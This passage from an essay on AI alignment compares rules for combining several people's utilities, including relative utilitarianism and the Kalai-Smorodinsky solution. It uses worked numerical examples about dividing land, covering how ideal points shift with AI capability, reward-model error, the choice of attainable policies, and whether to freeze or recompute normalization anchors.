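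Individual monotonicity doesn't protect Ana, because the ideal point that moved is Ben's. A rule that always picks an efficient outcome, treats people alike and ignores the scale of their utilities can't satisfy the stronger principle that nobody loses when the AI gains new options. Suppose the AI can at first do only one useful thing, which is worth 3 to each person. Then it gains two more policies, one worth 12 to Ana and 0 to Ben, the other worth 0 to Ana and 4 to Ben. The original policy is now worth exactly as much to both as a lottery with a 25% chance of Ana's favourite and a 75% chance of Ben's. Dividing Ana's numbers by 12 and Ben's by 4 makes the situation symmetric, so the rule has to give each of them half of their ideal point. Ana gets 6 and Ben gets 2, although he had 3 before. Nash's rule has the same problem, even though it doesn't use ideal points.

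A rule that compares utilities between people can ensure that no one loses when the AI can do more. In the example with A, B and C, giving Ana and Ben equal gains in raw units yields 7 each before C is added and 9.4 each afterwards. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) study a more general setting and show that, given some weak axioms, only egalitarian rules of this kind are monotonic. But equal gains are meaningful only if one of Ana's units is worth the same as one of Ben's, and their choices among gambles can't establish that.

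### Are the other options irrelevant?

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed that a society's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two, a condition he called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Relative utilitarianism violates it. In the example, adding C to the comparison makes the AI rank A above B instead of B above A. Börgers and Choo use a weaker condition, under which an option is irrelevant only if everyone regards it as equivalent to a lottery over the others. C isn't irrelevant in this sense, because no lottery over A, B and doing nothing is worth 90 to Ben.

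In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2023) argue that Arrow's framework contains two separate requirements. They use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" only for the requirement that people's opinions of infeasible options don't affect the ranking. The other requirement, menu independence, is that removing a feasible option doesn't change the ranking of the rest. They prove that no rule can satisfy both if its rankings must also obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, respect unanimous preferences and treat everyone alike. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also violates menu independence, because it measures each person's utility against their best feasible option.

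Relaxing either requirement leads to a form of relative utilitarianism, at least when there are enough possible options:

- If one relaxes menu independence, each person's scale runs from their worst to their best feasible option. This is the version in the example, and its anchors drift.
- If one relaxes independence of irrelevant alternatives, the scale runs from the worst to the best of all possible options, feasible or not. New abilities then don't move the anchors.

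According to Peitler and Schlag, Dhillon and Mertens implicitly assume menu independence, so their rule uses the fixed scale. Gonczarowski and Segev quote Dhillon and Mertens's assumption that the options include "each person's best and worst alternative within the 'universal' set". If C belongs to that set, Ben's scale runs to 90 even before the AI can do C. The AI then ranks A above B from the start, by 1.04 to 0.60. The ranking doesn't reverse when C becomes feasible, but only because Ben was already getting 4 because of an option the AI couldn't carry out.

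Peitler and Schlag defend the use of other options with an example from the economist David Pearce. Four of five children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth prefers y because it would cure an illness that kills that child under x. The children's preferences between x and y alone seem to favour x, four to one. Adding four infeasible options, in each of which a different one of the four children dies, shows how little those four have at stake, because the extra toy is almost worthless to them compared with staying alive.

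C arguably does the same for Ben, by showing that the difference between 4 and 9 is small compared with other things he cares about. But that was just as true before the AI could do C, so Pearce's example supports a fixed scale better than one that changes with the AI's abilities. Peitler and Schlag illustrate menu dependence with an example from Amartya Sen, in which someone declines the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two. The second apple changes what it means to take the first, but it is harder to see why C should change what A and B mean to Ben.

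A fixed scale has a difficulty too, because someone has to decide where the universal set ends, and each extension of the set lowers the weight of a person like Ben, who values every further acre equally. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, acknowledge that the 0-to-1 scale treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they don't, and defend this as an ethical judgement. With drifting anchors, this judgement also treats Ben's capacity as unchanged after C has raised his best outcome tenfold.

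Another criticism of relative utilitarianism, made by Gonczarowski and Segev, is that options worse for everybody can change the result. They report that Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason. Suppose that instead of C, the AI becomes able to poison the soil, which is worth −1 to Ana and −41 to Ben. Both would rather it did nothing. But if the worst feasible policy is the lower anchor, Ana's range grows from 10 to 11 and Ben's from 9 to 50. A now scores 1.90 and B only 1.55, so the AI switches from B to A. Ben loses 5 because the AI gained the ability to harm him badly, even though it would never use that ability.

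Their measure normalizes utilities over the efficient outcomes only, so poisoning the soil has no effect. C still causes the reversal, however, because C is efficient. Without C, the efficient outcomes give Ana between 5 and 10 and Ben between 4 and 9, and A and B tie at 1. With C, Ana's range is 0 to 10 and Ben's is 4 to 90, so A still scores 1 but B drops to 0.56. Their axioms permit this because they require independence of irrelevant options only when the ideal points and each person's lowest efficient utility stay the same.

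*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) makes a similar exception for the ideal point in a rule that modifies the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and extends it to any number of people. Such exceptions seem reasonable when an option really does set a new best case, but they leave the rule with no protection when the new best case exists only in a reward model.

### When the new policies are unfamiliar too

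So far, we have assumed that the developer knows how much C is worth to Ben. In practice, a new ability opens up outcomes that Ben has never judged, so his ideal point may rise because of the very outcomes that his reward model scores least reliably.

An earlier example shows how hard it is to tell drift from inflation. In it, ten unfamiliar policies with very large errors join 1,000 familiar ones. Suppose the ten become feasible only when the AI gains a new ability, and true utilities again have a standard deviation of 1. In the second row below, the new policies are no better on average than the old ones, while in the third they are worth 6 more on average.

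| Feasible policies | True ideal point | Estimate | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Ten new ones, no better | 3.2 | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| Ten new ones, much better | 7.5 | 21.5 | 13.9 |

The estimate rises steeply in both cases. Almost none of the rise in the second row is drift, and only about a quarter of it is in the third. A developer who sees the estimate go from 3.6 to between 15 and 22 can't infer that the AI has become more useful to the person. A more capable AI may also search its old policies more thoroughly, which can raise the estimate further.

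A model fitted only to familiar outcomes can also miss the difference between people whose wants are soon met and people who always want more. In the wasteland example, one acre is worth 5 to both Ana and Ben. Suppose the developer has asked them only about small plots and fits a straight line to each person's values for no land and one acre. The line is correct everywhere for Ben and off by only 0.8 for Ana at half an acre. With 24 acres, though, it predicts an ideal point of 120 for both of them, when Ana's is really 9.6. Her true ideal point has drifted upwards by a few points, and inflation accounts for the other 110.

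The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then gives Ana and Ben 12 acres each, instead of 4 and 20. Ana gains 1.2 and Ben loses 40. Relative utilitarianism can't be used to choose a division, because every division appears to have the same total.

The developer can prepare by asking about outcomes before the AI can produce them, much as the heart transplant researchers did. Their task was easier because the same six figures described every result. Asking early would also help with Ana's wood, since she can say today how much she would value 24 acres, but it helps less with an outcome that nobody has thought of yet.

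### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

AI abilities currently change within months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months at an 80% success rate. Even at the slower rate, task length grows about sevenfold in a year. These are mainly software tasks, and no known formula converts task length into utility for Ana or Ben. But a developer who estimates ideal points once a year would end up using estimates for a considerably weaker AI.

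Suppose the developer estimates the ideal points when the AI can bring 3 acres into use, and still relies on those estimates when it can bring 24 acres into use. The reward models in this example are perfect, so the estimates are not inflated.

| Ideal points in use | Rule | Ana's share of her true ideal point | Ben's share of his |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (9.6 and 120) | Either | 83% | 83% |
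| Outdated (7.5 and 15) | Relative utilitarianism | 52% | 96% |
| Outdated (7.5 and 15) | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 99% | 16% |

Under relative utilitarianism with the old figures, Ana still gets 1 acre and Ben gets all the new land. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ana about 20 of the 24 acres, because it keeps Ben's utility at twice hers and she gains so little from additional land.

Most of this error comes from Ben's outdated ideal point. If the developer updates only that, leaving Ana's at 7.5, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ana 71% of her true ideal point and Ben 91% of his. So if the developer can't ask everyone new questions each time the AI improves, it makes sense to start with the people whose wants the AI is furthest from meeting.

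## Which policies should count as attainable

So far, the feasible policy set has been every policy the AI could carry out. Every ideal point depends on whether this is the AI that Ana and Ben have now or one they might have in twenty years, and on whether the set includes policies that break the law.

### What one person could do, and what anyone could do

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 post *Synthesising divergent preferences* considers a person with conflicting moral intuitions, who leans towards total utilitarianism but also cares about equality. Armstrong would have an AI apply the min-max normalization to each intuition and then take a weighted sum. A commenter asked whether "the best policy" meant the best one a human could realistically follow or the best one for an agent of unlimited ability. Armstrong first answered that either would work.

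The commenter replied that realistic and unlimited policies lead to very different weights. Total hedonic utilitarianism values all the pleasure in the universe equally. An unlimited agent with this goal would convert the whole universe into pleasure, while one person with an equal share would control only an eight-billionth of it. The best policy is therefore 8 billion times as good for the unlimited agent. For a view with strongly diminishing returns, the ratio might be only 2 or 100. Switching from realistic to unlimited policies would therefore reduce the weight of hedonic utilitarianism, relative to the other view, by a factor of 80 million to 4 billion. Armstrong accepted this and chose the realistic version.

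The commenter then asked whose abilities count as realistic: the person's own, a typical human's, or those of the most capable human alive. If they are the person's own, an AI would derive different values from two people who are identical except in ability. This difference would also affect how the AI divides resources between people. Suppose Ben and his sister have the same tastes, and both value every acre at 5. He could clear 1 acre by hand and she could clear 10, so their ideal points are 5 and 50. If an AI now has 11 acres to divide between them, relative utilitarianism gives Ben all 11, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives his sister 10, even though they both want the same thing.

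Armstrong answered that normalization should measure how much difference it makes to a utility function's value whether the person works for it or against it. He added that this difference is huge if the person is about to program an AI. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* measures it as the most utility you would give up to take control of the decision from a nemesis who wants the opposite.

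That seems a sensible thing to measure, but it makes the realistic version much less modest. For someone about to program a very capable AI, the best realistic policy may be almost as good as an unlimited agent's, which brings back the factor of 8 billion. The reply works better against the objection about ability, at least when one AI serves everybody. How well Ben and his sister clear land by hand doesn't affect what each of them could get from sole control of the same AI.

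### Comparing the candidate sets

In the wasteland example, each person's best attainable outcome depends heavily on which policies count as attainable. Ana values x acres at 10x/(x + 1), Ben values each acre at 5, and the AI has 24 acres to divide between them. Suppose Ana and Ben could each clear 1 acre by hand, and some future AI could clear a million.

| Policies that define the ideal points | Ana's ideal point | Ben's ideal point | Ana's acres, relative utilitarianism | Ana's acres, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
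|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each could do unaided (1 acre) | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 22.1 |
| What today's AI can do (24 acres) | 9.6 | 120 | 4 | 4 |
| What a future AI could do (1 million acres) | 10 | 5 million | 24 | almost 0 |

Ana gets almost nothing or almost everything depending on the set of policies, and the two rules err in opposite directions. They agree only when the ideal points come from the 24 acres at stake, in which case each person gets 83% of what the AI could have given them. With the other sets, equal fractions mean little because they are fractions of something the AI isn't offering.

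Counting everything a future AI might do can also make ordinary choices look trivial. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives a similar example about moral theories. Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer. She is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose extremes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lies. If each theory is scaled from 0 to 1, lying moves her from 1 to 0 under the second theory, while saving a family of four adds only about a five-billionth under the utilitarian one. On this scale she should not lie, even if her confidence in the second theory were 0.000001%.

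A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed the opposite extreme, giving one extra dollar the same value for everyone so that remote possibilities have no influence. The commenter later conceded that this goes wrong when returns diminish. In the wasteland, the AI would keep any division of land that already exists. If Ana has 2 acres, the AI sets the weights so that a little more land is worth the same to her as to Ben. Since each further acre is worth less to her, moving land in either direction then lowers the total, so she keeps her 2 acres, just as she would have kept 10 if she had started with 10.

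A fixed KL budget is practical because a developer can search the whole set of policies it allows, at least approximately. But developers impose the budget because the reward model is unreliable far from the starting policy, so it doesn't mark the limit of what the AI can do. The budget also favours people whose tastes the starting policy already serves. Suppose Carla values some responses at 1 and all others at 0, and let q be the share of the starting policy's responses that she values. A policy that always gives her such a response needs a divergence of at least log(1/q), which is 3.0 if q is 5% and 13.8 if q is one in a million. With a budget of 3 and q at one in a million, the AI can give her a response she values only about 26% of the time. Her ideal point is then 0.26 instead of 1, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would treat 0.13 as half of her maximum.

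The set could also leave out policies that break the law or violate other people's rights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. It argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, and that everyone affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. Such standards could also decide which policies count towards an ideal point. Some such limit seems necessary, since hardly anyone would want Ana's ideal point to include theft. But if illegal policies are left out, a planning rule that forbade the pure wood would leave Ana worse off under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, as shown earlier, even though the AI would never have chosen the pure wood. An unjust law that closed off her best options would likewise reduce her share of what remained.

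Finally, the set that defines the scale can differ from the set the AI chooses from. Armstrong mentions that his work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill used a larger "normalisation set" for this purpose. Write N for that set and Π for the policies that the AI can choose. Relative utilitarianism then picks the policy π in Π that maximizes

the sum over i of (E[u_i | π] − m_i(N)) / (I_i(N) − m_i(N)).

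As with the universal set described earlier, new abilities don't change anyone's weight if N already contains them, but someone has to decide what N includes. The last row of the table uses a million acres as N and 24 acres as Π. The weights in that row are stable, but Ben gets nothing under relative utilitarianism.

### Policies that change what someone wants

Suppose the AI could plant the farm on the shared land and gradually persuade Ana to love open fields, until she rates the farm at 10. By her present preferences, this policy is worth 0 to her. If her later ratings count instead, it is worth 10 to her and 50 to Ben. Both then reach their ideal points, so relative utilitarianism, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Nash's rule all select it.

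The definition avoids this result if u_i represents the preferences Ana has before the AI influences her. But a developer who keeps training Ana's reward model on her new answers would gradually replace those preferences with the ones the AI has produced. In *A theory of human values*, Armstrong observes that people can come to endorse almost anything under the right conditions, if necessary through drugs or brain surgery. He therefore counts only preferences that people form in "reasonable" situations, and he doesn't want the AI to influence which situations qualify.

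Some policies that change preferences should count as attainable, because people sometimes want their preferences to change. A smoker, for example, may want to lose the craving for cigarettes. Armstrong's criterion allows for this, since a preference about an unusual situation counts if the person expresses it in a reasonable situation. The developer can ask Ana today how much she would value being persuaded to love fields, and if her answer is 2, the policy that persuades her is worth 2 to her.

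The case is harder if Ana would come to like farming by working on a farm for a year. She can't judge this change well in advance, and her opinion afterwards is partly a result of the policy. Whether the year counts as education or manipulation is a judgement that the developer can't derive from her utilities.

### Policies that are best for one person because they ruin another

Now suppose the AI could bankrupt Ben and buy his half of the land for Ana, which would be worth 30 to her and −200 to him. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers ignoring people's preferences for the suffering of others. He admits that the line is hard to draw, for example between wanting a higher status and wanting others to have a lower one. Ignoring such preferences wouldn't help here, because Ana wants the land and has nothing against Ben. A commenter there suggests a scale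 that isn't affected by options that are worse for everybody, but bankrupting Ben could still affect that scale because it is Ana's favourite option.

If this policy counts, Ana's ideal point rises from 10 to 30. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with lotteries then gives her 9.4 and Ben 15.7, instead of 6 and 30, and includes a 2% chance of bankrupting him. Relative utilitarianism, with both lower anchors at 0, scores mixed planting at 0.7 and the farm at 1. It therefore chooses the farm, and Ana gets nothing because her ideal point now includes what she could gain if the AI bankrupted Ben.

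The variant that counts only outcomes at least as good for everyone as no agreement defines the ideal point as

max over π in Π of E[u_i | π], subject to E[u_j | π] ≥ d_j for every person j,

where d_j is person j's utility without agreement, here 0. Ana's ideal point becomes 10.9. It comes from a lottery that bankrupts Ben with 9% probability and otherwise plants both wood and crops, which leaves his expected utility at exactly 0. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives Ana 6.3 and Ben 28.9, and relative utilitarianism returns to mixed planting.

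The restriction therefore removes most but not all of the effect. A stricter version would require every policy in a lottery to leave everyone at least as well off as no agreement. This would rule out bankrupting Ben, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would again give Ana 6 and Ben 30. But the stricter version is hard to justify by Ben's own utilities, which imply that he is indifferent between the 9% lottery and leaving the land idle.

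Both versions need a suitable disagreement point. If Ana would control the AI without an agreement, she would use it to bankrupt Ben, so the disagreement point would be 30 for her and −200 for him. The restriction would then no longer rule out bankrupting him, but would rule out every other policy, because no other policy is worth 30 to Ana.

With many people, the restriction can also exclude too many policies. Suppose a neighbour slightly prefers idle land to any use of it. Every policy except leaving the land idle makes the neighbour worse off than no agreement, so Ana's and Ben's ideal points both fall to 0. To prevent this, the developer has to decide whose losses matter enough to exclude a policy, perhaps by counting only violations of people's rights.

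### Freezing the anchors or recomputing them

The commenter on *Synthesising divergent preferences* also asked whether the AI should repeat the normalization as it learns more about the world. Armstrong said it should normalize once, at a specific time, because the results are inconsistent over time. The commenter objected that people would almost certainly regret this, which strongly suggests something is wrong with the idea.

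Armstrong replied that any normalization based on differences in future expected value depends on when one applies it. In his example, one utility can become 0 or 1 within the next day, after which nothing can change it by more than a ten-billionth. Another becomes 1 if the person does the same thing every day for ten years, and otherwise stays at 0. Both have a range of 1 today, but two days later the first has almost no range, so normalizing then would multiply its weight by billions. One could instead pick an idealized moment in the past, as if behind a veil of ignorance, but he notes that this still means picking a moment.

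Expected regret doesn't seem to be a decisive reason against freezing the anchors, because when there are several people, usually only some of them regret the freeze. With the outdated ideal points in the earlier example, relative utilitarianism gives Ana too little of the 24 acres and Ben too much, so only Ana regrets it.

Recomputing leads to foreseeable regret too. In the three-option example, the AI prefers B to A until C becomes feasible, and then prefers A to B. If the AI has to choose permanently between A and B now and knows that C will become feasible next year, it chooses B knowing that it will later wish it had chosen A. *Statistical normalization methods* uses this kind of regret as an argument for keeping the scale fixed as a decision-maker learns.

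It also proves that statistical methods such as the 0-to-1 scale can lead to cycles if they normalize separately for each decision. Under relative utilitarianism, for example, if there are only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent scores one at 1 and the other at 0, so the rule becomes a majority vote. Suppose Ana ranks three crops in the order oats, wheat, barley, Ben ranks them wheat, barley, oats, and Carla ranks them barley, oats, wheat. The AI then prefers oats to wheat, wheat to barley, and barley to oats, each by two votes to one.

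The paper instead recommends a single scale for all the decisions someone might face. It tentatively favors equalizing the variance of each theory's values, but one can also build the 0-to-1 scale this way, using the average range across those decisions. The average uses probabilities from before the decision-maker has learned anything, so later evidence doesn't change it. A single scale also lets some decisions matter more to one party than to another. The paper acknowledges that such a scale is much harder to use, but defends it as a standard for what is right rather than a practical procedure. An AI developer would still need actual numbers to apply it.

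Suppose Ana and Ben know only that the AI will be able to clear either 3 acres or 99, with equal probability. Their average ideal points are 8.7 and 255. The table compares relative utilitarianism on this fixed scale with a version that recomputes the ideal points once the acreage is known.

| Ideal points | Ana's acres out of 3 | Ana's acres out of 99 | Ana's average utility | Ben's average utility |
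|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | 1 | 9 | 7.0 | 230 |
| Fixed | 3 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 231 |

Ana and Ben both do better on average with the fixed scale. When land is scarce, Ana gets all of it because the first few acres matter most to her. In return, Ben gets a little more when land is plentiful. Recomputing the scale doesn't produce this trade because it changes their relative weights between the two cases.

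The disadvantage is that Ben gets nothing if the AI can clear only 3 acres. Wei Dai raised the same problem in a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, another of Armstrong's posts. If one fixes the scale before knowing how large the universe is, one would devote almost all effort to total utilitarianism after finding evidence for a larger universe, and almost none after finding evidence for a smaller one. Armstrong suggested normalizing separately for each possible size, though he wasn't sure it was the right fix. Total utilitarianism would then have less weight in large universes and more in small ones. In the wasteland, his suggestion gives the recomputed row, which is worse for both people on average.

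One possible defence of the fixed scale comes from Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), which describes the idea that a total utilitarian should act as if they had traded influence in this universe for influence in much larger ones. Similarly, Ben could regard his 3 acres as what he accepted in exchange for getting more out of 99. But Wei Dai acknowledges that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument, and Ben could object that he never agreed to such a trade.

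That objection is much weaker if Ana and Ben agree on the scale before they know what the AI will be able to do. They can do this only for abilities they foresee, and the averages depend on the probabilities they assign. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the scale fixed for foreseen abilities and recompute it only when the AI gains an ability nobody foresaw.

### Postponing most of the aggregation

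Another suggestion in the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* was to settle only part of the question now. For instance, two moral theories might each receive half of the resources, with most of the negotiation left until people understand aggregation better. An organization whose members had different values might do the same. One would then judge a rule by how well it works in the meantime, not by its formal elegance. The commenter who criticized Armstrong's 2019 post also preferred to keep options open, and would consider Armstrong's method only as a second best if time or competition forced a choice.

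In the wasteland, Ana and Ben could take 12 acres each for now. This split doesn't depend on estimates of their ideal points, so errors in those estimates wouldn't affect it. But it isn't neutral, because Ana gets 96% of what 24 acres would be worth to her and Ben gets only 50%. They would also have to avoid uses of the land that are hard to undo, which may affect one of them more than the other.

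Postponing may also be difficult if developers are competing. A commenter on *A theory of human values* thought that developers would probably need global coordination to avoid committing to particular values too early, unless researchers find a clearly correct way to settle philosophical questions in time.

Ana and Ben may not agree to wait before fixing their ideal points. Suppose they expect the AI to go from clearing 3 acres to clearing 99, and the ideal points they fix will not change later. Under relative utilitarianism, Ben would rather fix them now, because his weight falls as the AI becomes able to clear more land. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Ana would, because ideal points fixed now would give her about 95 of the 99 acres.
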